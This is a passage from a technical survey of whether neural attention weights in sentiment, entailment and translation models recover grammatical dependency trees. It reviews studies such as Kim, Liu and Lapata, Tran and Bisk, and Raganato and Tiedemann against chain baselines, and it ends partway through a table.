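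The first results gave little evidence of grammar. Kim and colleagues tested the layer on textual entailment, where accuracy was 85.8% without self-attention, 86.2% with ordinary self-attention and 86.8% with structured attention. Training the layer on parsed sentences first lowered the last figure to 86.5%. In the one tree they display, the layer finds the main verb, "fighting", but gives "The" the wrong governor. They saw this pattern in other sentences too but did not report a treebank score. (They also tested structured attention on translation, but there it selected runs of adjacent characters or words rather than trees.)

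### Reviews as trees of words and sentences

Liu and Lapata applied tree-constrained attention to sentiment analysis. Their network first links the words in each sentence, then the sentences in the review. At each level, an LSTM reads the words or sentences in both directions and produces a vector of 100 numbers for each. The network uses 25 of these numbers only to score links and the other 75 for the content that passes along the links.

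They trained it on 335,000 Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, 348,000 IMDB film reviews with ten possible ratings, and 92,000 Czech film reviews labelled positive, neutral or negative. They chose Czech partly because its freer word order produces more crossing links. The figures below are percentage accuracies.

| Attention | Yelp | IMDB | Czech films |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 47.5 | 80.5 |
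| Ordinary | 67.7 | 48.2 | 81.4 |
| Tree-constrained, words and sentences | 68.6 | 49.2 | 82.1 |

The constraint adds 0.7 to 1.0 points to ordinary attention, about as much as ordinary attention adds to none.

To examine the trees, Liu and Lapata extracted maximum spanning trees. Their only comparison with a parser uses a version of the network trained on entailment rather than sentiment. They describe the share of links that matched the Stanford parser's, 38.7%, as a large number, but they give no score for a trivial tree. Judging by the chain baselines for English in the first section, links between neighbouring words could account for much of the 38.7%.

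The trees were also flatter than the parser's, with an average height of 5.78 compared with 8.99. In one example, both "at" and "bar" attach directly to "drink". Liu and Lapata suggest that information reaches a word more effectively through direct links. This seems plausible, but it is not a grammatical reason for the attachments.

For the review datasets, the paper describes only the trees between sentences. In a review of a barbecue restaurant, it interprets most links as joining a statement to a sentence that elaborates on it. In a Czech review of a spoof film, the network links "God, I laughed a lot!" to a later sentence that calls the film one of the best parodies the reviewer has seen. Both sentences are enthusiastic, so the link could just as easily come from the opinion words as from the structure of the review.

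Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations*, tested this network much more thoroughly. They trained every version four times from different random starting parameters. They used Yelp, Congressional debates that Liu and Lapata had also used, and three new tasks that should depend more on how a text is organised. Two of the new tasks are to distinguish very good science journalism from typical articles, in one case with the topics matched. The third is to recognise the original order of a text's sentences.

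They also fixed an error in the released code and made information move up the tree by updating each sentence from its possible dependents instead of its possible governors. The original code gave similar results. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the corrected network and for versions without some or all of its attention.

| Task | Full network | No links between sentences | No links at all |
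|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings | 68.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Votes in debates | 77.8 | 81.4 | 77.3 |
| Writing quality | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Writing quality, matched topics | 81.1 | 79.3 | 76.2 |
| Sentence order | 94.8 | 95.1 | 94.7 |

Links between sentences help only on the writing-quality task with matched topics, and they make the debate results worse. Ferracane and colleagues conclude that links between words help on every task except the first writing-quality task. On Yelp, the only sentiment task, the gain is 0.08 points before rounding, less than the variation between runs.

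Liu and Lapata had found a gain of 1.9 points on Yelp from using both kinds of link together. The full network scores about the same in both studies, but the version without attention scores 1.4 points higher in the later one, so most of the original gain came from a weak baseline. The later study doesn't include a version with ordinary attention, so its gains on the other tasks may not depend on the tree constraint.

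The trees had very little structure. In 73% of the Yelp trees, the root was one of the first two or last two sentences and every other sentence depended directly on it. Ferracane and colleagues call such trees vacuous. Vacuous trees made up 38% of the trees for debates and all of the trees for sentence order.

The root sentences of the Yelp trees contained unusually many words that reveal the rating, such as "star", "underwhelmed", the German "sterne", and "uuu", which one prolific reviewer used for stars. Reviewers often give their verdict at the start or end, so the network seems to use the sentence with the verdict as the root and attach everything else to it. This is much like the rule from the first section that attaches every word to "good".

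Ferracane and colleagues then tried to get better trees on the task with matched topics, the only one where links between sentences had helped. Removing the LSTM that reads the sentences in order raised the average height of the trees from 4.0 to 11.5, but accuracy fell from 81.1% to 77.8%. The LSTM had evidently been capturing some of the information that the tree was supposed to capture. Then letting information travel four more steps along the links raised accuracy to 81.7%, with an average height of 9.6.

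The improved trees were still very different from those of a parser for Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes how parts of a text support or elaborate on one another. The parser's trees had an average height of 25.1, and 57% of their sentences had no dependents, compared with 81% in the improved trees.

These results all concern links between sentences. Neither study compared a sentiment network's word trees with a treebank, so the flat trees between sentences are a reason to be cautious about the word trees, but they don't show how accurate the word trees are.

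### Translation and the influence of the target language

Links between words matter more in translation. In "The boy sitting next to the girls ordered a coffee", a translator into German has to know that the subject of "ordered" is "boy", not "girls", to choose the singular "bestellte" over the plural "bestellten". *Inducing Grammars with and for Neural Machine Translation* (Tran and Bisk, 2018) uses this example to motivate a translation network whose attention over the source sentence is constrained to form a dependency tree.

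The network is an LSTM encoder and decoder with ordinary cross-attention. For each source word, the matrix-tree calculation gives a probability for every possible governor, and the encoder stores the average of the governors' vectors, weighted by these probabilities. When the decoder attends to a source word, it applies the same attention weight to that word's average. For example, if the decoder gives "ordered" a weight of 0.9 and "boy" has a probability of 0.8 of being its governor, "boy" contributes with a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A gate then controls how much of this extra vector the decoder uses for the next word.

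Tran and Bisk compared the network with one that has no self-attention and with one whose self-attention has no tree constraint. The scores are in BLEU.

| Translation | No self-attention | Ordinary self-attention | Tree-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 28.94 | 29.43 | 29.45 |
| English to German | 23.44 | 24.03 | 24.26 |
| Russian to English | 30.17 | 30.22 | 30.41 |
| English to Russian | 26.41 | 26.91 | 27.05 |
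| Russian to Arabic | 37.04 | 37.41 | 37.49 |

The tree-constrained network has the highest score in every row, but about three quarters of its average gain comes from self-attention rather than the tree constraint. Tran and Bisk call the remaining difference marginal and not significant.

They extracted maximum spanning trees and scored them against Universal Dependencies annotations. The next table gives the percentage of correct links, first counting direction and then ignoring it. The chain in the table links every word to the previous word or every word to the next, whichever scores better.

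| Source and target | Tree-constrained network | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 27.8 / 42.6 | 34.0 / 40.9 |
| English to Russian | 33.1 / 48.9 | 34.0 / 40.9 |
| German to English | 21.5 / 38.0 | 34.4 / 41.5 |
| Russian to English | 24.8 / 41.9 | 32.9 / 47.3 |
| Russian to Arabic | 28.9 / 50.4 | 32.9 / 47.3 |

The network never beats the chain when the direction of dependencies counts. If direction is ignored, it beats the chain in three of the five rows. Its 8-point lead for English to Russian is the best evidence of grammar from any network in this section.

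The design may explain why direction causes so much trouble. The decoder gets extra information only about a word's governor. To choose the form of "bestellte" when translating "ordered", it needs information about "boy", so "boy" has to be the governor of "ordered". In Universal Dependencies the verb governs its subject, so the useful link is the reverse of the annotated one. The tree that Tran and Bisk display for this sentence makes "the boy" the governor of "ordered". They describe a governor in the network's trees as, roughly, whatever is "helpful when translating".

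They also point out that the LSTM gives each word a vector that summarises its neighbours. Attending to "the" may therefore be almost as good as attending to "boy", although it counts as an error when scored against the treebank.

The English trees match the treebank better when the target is Russian rather than German, and the Russian trees match it better when the target is Arabic rather than English. Tran and Bisk attribute this to word forms. Russian and Arabic mark more agreement, so learning which words belong together is more useful for translating into them.

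Their other results complicate this explanation. They also trained a version in which the decoder uses separate attention weights to look up governors. Its English trees scored 23.6% with German as the target and only 12.8% with Russian, and its Russian trees scored 19.3% with English and 11.6% with Arabic. In both cases, the order of the target languages is reversed. The amount and type of training text also differed between language pairs. English and Russian had 2.1 million sentence pairs, while Russian and Arabic had 11.1 million from United Nations documents. The trees clearly change with the target language, but it is still unclear whether richer word forms make them more grammatical.

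The constraint isn't necessary for a good score either. With separate attention weights, the network with ordinary self-attention scored 35.2% on English to Russian when the direction of each dependency counted, slightly above both the chain and the tree-constrained network.

Better trees also didn't mean better translations. In another version, where each word takes only its most probable governor instead of an average, the tree score for Russian to Arabic rose from 28.9% to 30.3%, but BLEU fell from 37.49 to 37.33. The gate is most open when the decoder is about to write a verb. Links that matter only when it is nearly closed hardly affect the translation, but they count as much as any others in the tree score.

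### Starting from a parser

A network that can't learn grammar by itself might retain it if it is taught grammar first. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2017) tested this on English-to-Japanese translation in *Neural Machine Translation with Source-Side Latent Graph Parsing*. In their network, each source word spreads a total weight of 1 over its possible governors. The weights don't have to form a tree, so the resulting graph can contain loops. They trained one version from scratch and another that first learned to parse from annotated Wall Street Journal sentences. The table gives BLEU scores for different numbers of training pairs.

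| Source of the links | 20,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 1.3 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from translation alone | 14.31 | 28.70 | 39.19 |
| Learned from a treebank, then from translation | 16.81 | 29.06 | 39.42 |
| A parser's fixed links | 13.34 | 26.83 | – |
| Equal weight for every link | 15.13 | 28.25 | – |
| No links | 15.37 | 28.60 | 38.96 |

The first two columns are averages over five runs on development data, and the last column is from the test set. Starting with a treebank helps most when there is little translation data. Fixed links from a parser do worse than no links.

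Hashimoto and Tsuruoka extracted a tree from each graph and scored it on Wall Street Journal sentences. The pre-trained parser's unlabelled attachment score was 92.52% before translation training and 18.94% afterwards. The version trained from scratch scored 24.52%, so the pre-trained version ended up with less grammatical trees, yet it translated better. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka give no chain baseline, but judging by those for other English treebanks, neither final score is likely to beat one.

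They take this as a sign that a treebank provides useful guidance at the start, even if the final links need not match it. The treebank could also have helped by improving the word vectors, even if the links themselves contributed nothing. Pretraining also teaches the network to recognise parts of speech, and the LSTM vectors that the parser uses go straight into the translation encoder.

Some of the lost agreement may come from links to the full stop. In the version trained from scratch, the links from many words to the full stop had large weights, probably because the full stop's vector contains information about the whole sentence. But a link that differs from the parser's isn't always wrong. In "a path which crosses a sphere obliquely existed", the pretrained parser attaches "obliquely" to "existed", while both networks with learned links produce a translation in which the path crosses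 the sphere obliquely. This is a single example, which Hashimoto and Tsuruoka simplified by hand from a longer sentence.

### When the tree constraint helps a task

Corro and Titov (2019), in *Learning Latent Trees with Stochastic Perturbations and Differentiable Dynamic Programming*, built a network that adds Gumbel noise to the link scores and then finds a tree without crossing links. It samples whole trees, whereas structured attention averages over them. The network then passes information between each word and its governor and dependents, once or twice depending on the number of layers.

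To isolate the effect of the constraint, they tested an otherwise identical network without it, in which each word could take any governor. They also tested a chain of neighbouring words. The figures are the accuracies of two-layer networks on textual entailment, for the kinds of text in the training data and for other kinds.

| Links | Same kinds of text (%) | Other kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 68.9 |
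| Free choice of governor | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| Chain | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| Latent tree | 73.2 | 72.9 |

The tree beats free choice by 4.5 points on familiar kinds of text, but a chain, which learns no links, beats it by 3.6. The tree has a clearer lead over the chain on other kinds of text. With one layer instead of two, the tree and the chain are almost equal on both kinds of text.

The induced trees also look a lot like chains. Every link runs from left to right, which no grammar of English would produce, and the trees divide sentences into short spans. This network has no LSTM, and Corro and Titov suspect that its trees compensate by passing information along the sentence in order.

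For sentiment, Corro and Titov used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank without its phrase labels. Their model reached 84.6% accuracy with latent trees and 83.8% with a parser's trees, a difference of about 15 test sentences. A simple classifier that counts words and adjacent pairs comes close to both, and Corro and Titov acknowledge that the dataset may be a poor test of learned structure. They didn't try letting each word choose its governor freely on this task, so the benefit of the tree constraint for sentiment is unknown.

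The constraint helps most when the input is nested. Kim and colleagues trained networks to rewrite arithmetic formulas from prefix notation, which puts the operator first, to infix notation, which puts it between the numbers. When brackets were nested four deep, networks with tree-constrained attention produced on average 64.5% of the output before their first mistake, compared with 23.3% for networks with ordinary attention. Closing brackets mostly attended to opening ones.

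Corro and Titov also built a task that could be solved only by using the links. The network had to predict how many arguments each operation in a formula takes, but the part that made the prediction received the same vector for every symbol, so only the links distinguished the symbols. The learned links matched the correct tree 99.7% of the time, so this kind of training can find the right structure when the task requires it.

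Even there, high accuracy did not mean that the trees were correct. When the network was trained without the random noise, 98.1% of its answers were still correct, but only 83.2% of its links were. Corro and Titov think the LSTM that scored the links had already computed the answers and passed them on encoded in the tree.

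## Attention from the translated word to the source sentence

The dependency tree in Tran and Bisk's network joins source words to one another. A separate mechanism, cross-attention, links each translated word to the source sentence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced it in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* so that the decoder no longer had to work from a single vector for the whole sentence.

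Their encoder reads the sentence in both directions and produces a vector h_j for each source word j. Before the decoder writes word i of the translation, it has a state s_{i−1}, which summarises what it has written so far. The weights come from three steps:

1. A small learned network, a, scores every source word: e_ij = a(s_{i−1}, h_j)
2. Softmax turns the scores for word i into its attention weights, α_ij
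3. The decoder receives the weighted average of the source vectors: c_i = Σⱼ α_ij h_j

The decoder then uses c_i to compute the probabilities for the next word. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75.

Bahdanau and colleagues interpret α_ij as the probability that word i of the translation is "aligned to, or translated from" source word j. They drew the weights for four sentences as grids, with a row for each French word and a column for each English word. The large weights mostly follow the diagonal. One exception is the translation of "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", where the weights peak at "Area" for "zone", then at "Economic" and "European" for the next two French words. Three of the four sentences were chosen at random, which makes them better evidence than a single chosen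 example. The paper doesn't score the grids against human alignments, though it was natural to read them as alignments because they look like a translator's word-by-word notes.

### Alignment and dependency

An alignment joins a word to its translation, whereas a dependency joins two words of the same sentence. A perfect alignment between "The film was not good" and "Le film n'était pas bon" joins "bon" to "good" and "pas" to "not", but it doesn't show that "not" depends on "good". The maximum spanning tree algorithm can't build a dependency tree from the alignment, because it requires a table with the same words in its rows and columns.

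Any evidence of dependencies has to come from the attention weight on source words other than the aligned one. Suppose the row for "bon" has a weight of 0.6 on "good", 0.2 on "not" and a total of 0.2 on all other words. Since "bon" translates "good", one could read the weight on "not" as a link between "good" and "not". The row for "pas" might suggest the same link, with most of its weight on "not" and some on "good", so the direction of the dependency would be unclear.

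Bahdanau and colleagues give a real example of such a link. To translate "the" in "the man", the decoder has to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" based on the noun. The row for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man". Here, the noun that determines the translation of "the" also happens to be the word that "the" depends on in the English sentence.

### Displaced grids

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compares cross-attention in recurrent translation networks with the output of fast-align, a conventional alignment tool, for six language directions. The match score is the share of translated words whose most attended source word is the one fast-align aligned with them. The weight score is the average share of a translated word's attention that goes to the source words fast-align aligned with it.

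| Translation | Match (%) | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| English to German | 77.2 | 63.2 |
| Czech to English | 78.0 | 63.3 |
| English to Czech | 76.1 | 59.7 |
| Russian to English | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| English to Russian | 73.4 | 64.1 |

Five of the six directions agree fairly well with the tool. But there is no score for a simple diagonal, which would probably also match many of the alignments between languages with similar word order.

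In the German-to-English example that Koehn and Knowles show, every large attention weight is one position away from the right word. The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch, which they had also seen with other training data. Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification*, suspect that the encoder passes information about a word to its neighbour's vector, where the decoder can find it.

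Displacement can mislead a search for dependencies. If every weight fell one word to the side of the aligned word, the method described above would link each source word to its neighbour. This trivial chain could still get a respectable undirected score.

### Where the rest of the weight goes

*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) comes closest to reading dependencies from cross-attention. Ghader and Monz trained two recurrent networks on 4.2 million German-English sentence pairs and tested them on 508 hand-aligned pairs. Only one of the networks feeds the result of each attention step into the next.

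They first measured the alignment error rate:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Here A is the set of links read from the network, S is the set of links the annotators were sure of, and P is S plus the links they considered possible. A perfect alignment scores 0. The network with the extra input scored 0.37 and the other 0.60, while GIZA++, another conventional alignment tool, scored 0.31. The network with the extra input also translated better, with 27.18 BLEU against 23.85 on the same sentences.

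However, the relationship between close alignment and accurate prediction depends on the part of speech. In the better network, attention differed from human alignment almost twice as much for verbs as for nouns, yet the network predicted verbs more accurately. It predicted nouns better when its attention matched the alignment more closely, but a closer match made little difference for verbs.

Ghader and Monz then parsed the German sentences automatically and recorded the grammatical role of each word that received attention weight but was not aligned to the translated word. The last column below lists the roles with the largest shares of this unaligned weight.

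| English word being written | Weight on aligned words (%) | Recipients of the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 68 | Punctuation 16, complements of prepositions 12, adjectives or numbers 10, determiners 10 |
| Verb | 49 | Adverbials, including negation 16, punctuation 14, auxiliaries 9, objects 9, subjects 9 |
| Conjunction | 50 | Punctuation 28, adverbials 11, members of a coordination 10 |

Over all words, 54% of the attention weight went to aligned words. The share ranged from 36% for particles such as "off" to 73% for numerals.

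For verbs, 43% of the remaining weight, or about 22% of the total, went to the verb's subject, objects, auxiliaries and adverbials, which are all closely tied to it grammatically. Ghader and Monz conclude that the network needs these words to translate a verb correctly.

However, the table is weaker evidence for dependencies than it looks. A role describes a word's relation to its own governor, which may not be the verb the network is translating. In a sentence with two clauses, weight on the other verb's subject would still count as weight on a subject. The study also doesn't report how common each role is. If one German word in eleven were a subject, attention spread evenly over the sentence would give subjects the same 9%. Determiners and adjectives are usually beside their noun, so attention spreading from the noun to neighbouring words could produce the figures for nouns.

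A fairer test would count only the weight on words that the parse joins directly to the aligned word, and compare it with the weight on other words at the same distance. Another useful test would remove the extra weight and check whether verb translations get worse. The weak relation between alignment and accuracy for verbs shows that attention can fall on other words without much harm, but not that this helps translation.

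### Weight on the end of the sentence

Punctuation receives a lot of attention in all three rows of the table, for no obvious grammatical reason. In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) found an explanation in a Transformer they trained on 1.9 million German-English pairs. They used the same 508 hand-aligned sentences and found that, in 60.6% of the errors in the layer that aligned words best, a word's largest weight went to the final punctuation mark or the artificial end-of-sentence marker.

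The value vector of the end marker is almost zero, so even a large weight on it adds almost nothing. When the marker takes most of the weight, little information from the source reaches the decoder, which continues mainly with what it already has. In one of five training runs, the final full stop took on this role instead. (A later section deals with value vectors and the size of weights more generally.)

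Ferrando and Costa-jussà checked whether the network relies less on the source at these points by adding a little random noise to the source word vectors and measuring how much the probability of the next word varied. They did the same for the words already translated. In their example sentence, "gentlemen" relied heavily on the preceding English words, especially "ladies", and its attention weight went mostly to the end of the German sentence. The first piece of the rare name "Burtone" relied almost entirely on the source.

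A bad alignment can still accurately show how the network makes its prediction. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that attention weights "largely explain" the predictions, but the comparison with the noise test is shown for one sentence. The figures for the whole test set are less direct. They give the share of words with more than half of their weight on the end of the sentence: 49.1% for prepositions and similar words, 24% for nouns, 12.4% for verbs, 9.4% for determiners and 4.5% for auxiliaries. Ferrando and Costa-jussà take this to mean that function words depend more on the preceding translation. Prepositions fit this explanation, but determiners and auxiliaries are also function words, and both rank below nouns. Nouns may rank high because later pieces of a split word are easy to predict from earlier ones.

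The most interesting links here for studying dependencies are between words of the translation. Cross-attention can't capture these links because it only connects translated words to source words. Besides the link between "ladies" and "gentlemen", a gradient-based measure showed that "by" relied most on "begin" in "begin by thanking", and that "thanking" strongly influenced "for". Only the first of these three pairs is a dependency in Universal Dependencies, but all three would be under a scheme in which prepositions govern their phrases. The decoder can only use words it has already written, so its links may tend to match the scheme in which the preposition depends on an earlier word, but three pairs from one sentence are too few to confirm this.

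Two simple corrections removed about half of the alignment error. Setting the weights on the final tokens to zero lowered the error rate from 47.7% to 39.3%. Assigning each row to the word the decoder had just read, rather than the one it was about to write, lowered it further to 23.5%. GIZA++ scored 21.0%, which differs from its score above, so error rates are hard to compare between studies. The choice of which word a row belongs to therefore strongly affects the error rate. It may also have contributed to the displaced grids, though neither study tests this.

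### Attention without an encoder

If attention weights miss the aligned source word because the encoder mixes neighbouring words into each vector, removing the encoder should improve the alignment. Tang and colleagues tried this with a Transformer whose decoder attends directly to vectors that encode only each source word and its position.

| Translation | Alignment error, with encoder | Without | BLEU, with encoder | Without |
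|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.43 | 0.41 | 32.6 | 29.5 |
| Chinese to English | 0.43 | 0.46 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Without an encoder, the alignment improved slightly for German and got slightly worse for Chinese, so mixing within the encoder can't be the main reason for the mismatch in both languages. The attention weights were also more spread out. Tang and colleagues think attention then has to collect the context the encoder would otherwise have supplied.

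The encoder-free network is a promising place to look for dependencies because attention to "man" can only be attention to that word and its position. But Tang and colleagues didn't measure which grammatical relations received the extra weight, and a more even distribution could just mean that the weight was spread across all the source words.

### Translation by decoder-only models

Many recent translation systems are large language models with no separate encoder or cross-attention. The instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far form one text, and self-attention runs over all of it. To get a translation-to-source grid, one has to take only the rows for the translated words and the columns for the source words, so the weights in each row no longer sum to 1.

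*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses attention weights from Google's Gemma-4 E4B to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. The system stops writing when the weights point too far beyond the source words it has heard. Fuxa and Macháček scored each of the model's 336 attention heads by how often its largest source weight fell on the aligned word, and kept the best eight for each target language. The alignments came from another language model. Together, the eight heads found the aligned word 90.4% of the time for German, 93.5% for Chinese and 91.9% for Italian, compared with 65.8% to 68.5% for all 336 heads.

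In Fuxa and Macháček's diagnostic examples, 17% of the attention weight went to the source sentence and 81% went to other parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the translation already accepted. Some of that 81% may work like the end marker in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's Transformer, but Fuxa and Macháček treat it as a normal result of putting everything into one text. Choosing heads for alignment also makes them less useful for finding dependencies, because a head that pointed from a translated verb to its subject would score badly and would not be chosen.

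There is better evidence that decoder-only models use their alignment links. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a small set of alignment heads in every model they studied, and the set was much the same for different language pairs. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

However, translation quality can drop for reasons other than lost word links. *Translation Heads* (2026) separates heads that carry the meaning of the sentence from heads that identify the target language. Removing 1% of the language heads left the model unable to write in the right language, while removing the heads that carry meaning caused a more gradual decline. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that only some of the important heads concentrate on source words, while others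 focus on the words that indicate the task or spread their weight evenly.

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that removing ten translation heads from each of two models weakened the models' preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in all eight target languages. The heads evidently matter for grammar as well as for translation, but the test measures the models' output, so it doesn't show whether the weights in those heads join words to their governors.

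## Self-attention inside translation encoders

A self-attention table in a Transformer's encoder has the words of the source sentence along both sides, unlike a cross-attention table, so the spanning tree method applies directly. Tran and Bisk's translation network had an LSTM under its attention, but a Transformer has no recurrent network, and one word can affect another word's vector only through self-attention. If the encoder relates a verb to its subject, at least one head must carry the information, directly or through other words.

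### The first displayed heads

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) shows a few heads from the fifth of its encoder's six layers. In one sentence, many heads connect the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. This link matches a real dependency, since "difficult" depends on "making" in Universal Dependencies. In another sentence, two heads concentrate the weights of "its" very sharply, apparently linking the pronoun to what it refers to. That link is not a dependency, because "its" depends on the noun it modifies.

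Vaswani and colleagues worded their captions cautiously, and in the main text they claimed only that many heads "appear to exhibit behavior related to the syntactic and semantic structure" of sentences. They gave no scores or baselines for this. With 48 or 96 heads to choose from, a few could seem to follow grammar by chance.

*Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (2018) tests the pronoun reading in a different translation network, which can also attend to a second sentence for context. The results show why baselines matter. For "you", the network's attention agreed with an automatic tool on the noun referred to in 67% of cases, compared with 63% for always choosing the first noun and 42% for choosing at random. For "it", attention agreed with human judges in 72% of cases, but always choosing the last noun also does well for that pronoun.

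### A tree from every head

Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, ran the first large test of the syntactic reading. They trained seven networks to translate from English, each with six encoder layers of eight heads, and extracted a maximum spanning tree from every head for each of 1,000 English sentences. They took each tree's root from the Universal Dependencies annotation. They kept words whole instead of splitting them into pieces, which lowered translation quality.

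| Target language | Training pairs (millions) | Best head's UAS (%) | Its layer | Heads above the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 51.4 | 36.02 | 6 | 3 of 48 |
| German | 25.7 | 35.94 | 2 | 4 of 48 |
| Chinese | 23.9 | 38.87 | 4 | 4 of 48 |
| Russian | 9.1 | 36.08 | 3 | 4 of 48 |
| Finnish | 3.0 | 35.30 | 2 | 1 of 48 |
| Estonian | 1.1 | 35.07 | 2 | 0 of 48 |
| Turkish | 0.2 | 31.81 | 1 | 0 of 48 |

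The chain in the last column is the right-branching tree, which scores 35.08%. A left-branching chain scores 10.39%, and random weights score 10.1%. The best head, in the fourth layer of the English-to-Chinese encoder, beats random weights by 28.8 points but the right-branching chain by only 3.8. A supervised parser scores 88.22% on the same sentences.

Raganato and Tiedemann noticed that the trees with higher scores mostly link each word to the next one, as the chain does, which explains why so many of the best heads score about 35%. Heads that seemed to find longer links, such as one between "dress" and "stuffy", often did not have the best scores.

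Networks trained on more data produce better trees, up to a point. The Turkish and Estonian networks have no head that scores above the chain, while the four networks with the most data have three or four each. But the networks also translate into different languages, and among those with plenty of data, tree scores did not increase with translation quality.

An encoder with low tree scores can still contain grammatical information. When Raganato and Tiedemann froze the encoders and trained a small network to read parts of speech from their word vectors, the network reached a precision of up to 93.2%.

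### Combining heads and layers

A dependency tree might also be spread over several heads, with one head tracking subjects and another objects. Mareček and Rosa (2018), in *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, combined all 16 heads in each of the six layers of an English-to-German encoder.

For each layer, they averaged the 16 tables and added 1 to each word's weight on itself to represent the residual connection, which carries a word's vector past the attention mechanism unchanged. They then divided each row by its new total. For example, if "not" has average weights of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on "good", its new weights are 1.2/2 = 0.6 and 0.8/2 = 0.4. Carrying these weights up through the layers gives an estimate of how much each source word contributes to each position at the top.

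To build an undirected tree, they scored each pair of words i and j by how often other positions attend to both:

score(i, j) = Σₘ w[m, i] · w[m, j]

Here w[m, i] is the share of position m that comes from word i. A position with shares of 0.5 from "not" and 0.4 from "good" adds 0.2 to that pair's score. The tree then joins all the words in the way that gives the largest total score.

In 42 sentences from the Penn Treebank, content words tended to become the centres of small groups, with function words attached to them as leaves, as in Universal Dependencies. Mareček and Rosa found these similarities surprising but did not quantify them. A simpler explanation for the centres is that a word that receives a lot of weight from every position has a high score with almost every other word, so it will become a centre whatever its grammatical role.

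They tried to add directions to the links too, but found no sensible way to do so, because many relations seemed to have no clear direction. Averaging could also make a specialised head disappear from the combined table, because a single head that puts all of a word's weight on its governor adds only 1/16 to the average, and the residual connection halves that to about 0.03.

### Phrases from balustrades

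In a later study, *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, Mareček and Rosa (2019) kept the heads separate and looked for constituents. They inspected encoders with 96 heads for all six translation directions among English, French and German. In about two thirds of the heads, runs of neighbouring words attended to the same position. Each run appears as a vertical bar in a picture of the attention table, and a row of bars looks like a staircase railing, hence the name "balustrade". The words in a run often formed a phrase, such as a noun with its article.

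Their algorithm turns these runs into a binary tree in four steps:

1. In every row of every head, keep the largest weight and set the others to zero.
2. Treat each run of neighbouring words that attend to the same position as a candidate phrase. Its weight is the average of the attention weights in the run. If several heads produce the same phrase, add up its weights.
3. Divide each weight by the average weight of all candidates of the same length. Without this step, short phrases would win because they occur in more heads.
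4. Find the binary tree with the highest score. The score of a split is the average of four numbers, which are the weights of the two parts and the scores of the best trees inside them.

Take "The film was not good" and suppose that in one head "The" and "film" both attend to "film", with weights of 0.9 and 0.7, while the other three words attend to "good" with 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The candidates are "The film", with a weight of 0.8, and "was not good", with 0.7. If a second head adds "not good" with 0.6 and otherwise only single words, the two-word phrases have an average weight of 0.7. After step 3, "The film" has 1.14, "not good" has 0.86 and "was not good" has 1. The best tree separates "The film" from "was not good" and then "was" from "not good". (These weights are invented.)

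Mareček and Rosa compared the trees with the Stanford parser's output on 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament.

| Source and target | Trees from attention (F1) | Best balanced tree (F1) | Untrained encoder (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 32.8 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| English to French | 32.6 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| German to English | 42.6 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| German to French | 43.6 | 34.8 | 29.3 |
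| French to English | 41.9 | 31.3 | 25.3 |
| French to German | 44.2 | 31.3 | 25.3 |

The trees beat the better baseline by 6 to 13 points in every row. Training matters, since the same algorithm does much worse on an untrained encoder. The F1 here is more lenient than the one used for latent trees, because a phrase counts as correct if it doesn't partly overlap a phrase in the parse. "Not good" would count as correct even if the parse had only "was not good".

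The comparison has no right-branching chain as a baseline. This matters most for English, where Mareček and Rosa describe the parser's trees as strongly right-branching. A chain might well score above 32.8, so the German and French results are better evidence of grammar than the English ones.

Some errors would be errors under any theory of grammar. In one sentence, the tree joined "their plants" and "have been damaged" only at the root. Longer runs also often attended to a comma or conjunction, so some of the phrases may come from punctuation dividing the sentence.

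### Heads for single relations

Instead of asking for a whole tree, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, asked which job each head does. They trained encoders with 48 heads to translate from English to Russian, German and French, and found three kinds of specialised head:

- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time, in practice the previous or next word.
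- A syntactic head finds one particular dependency relation at least 10% more accurately than a positional rule does.
- A rare-word head, in the first layer, points to the least frequent words in the sentence. In a network trained on film subtitles, it chose the rarest word in 66% of cases and one of the two rarest in 83%, not counting sentences made up entirely of very common words.

To test for syntactic heads, they automatically parsed many new sentences and checked how often a word's largest attention weight fell on the other word in a relation. The baseline again uses the most common distance between the two words. The next table shows the scores of the best head and the baseline, as percentages, for two English-to-Russian networks. One was trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs of mostly news and similar text, and the other on 6 million pairs of subtitles.

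| Attending word and its target | News: head / baseline | Subtitles: head / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
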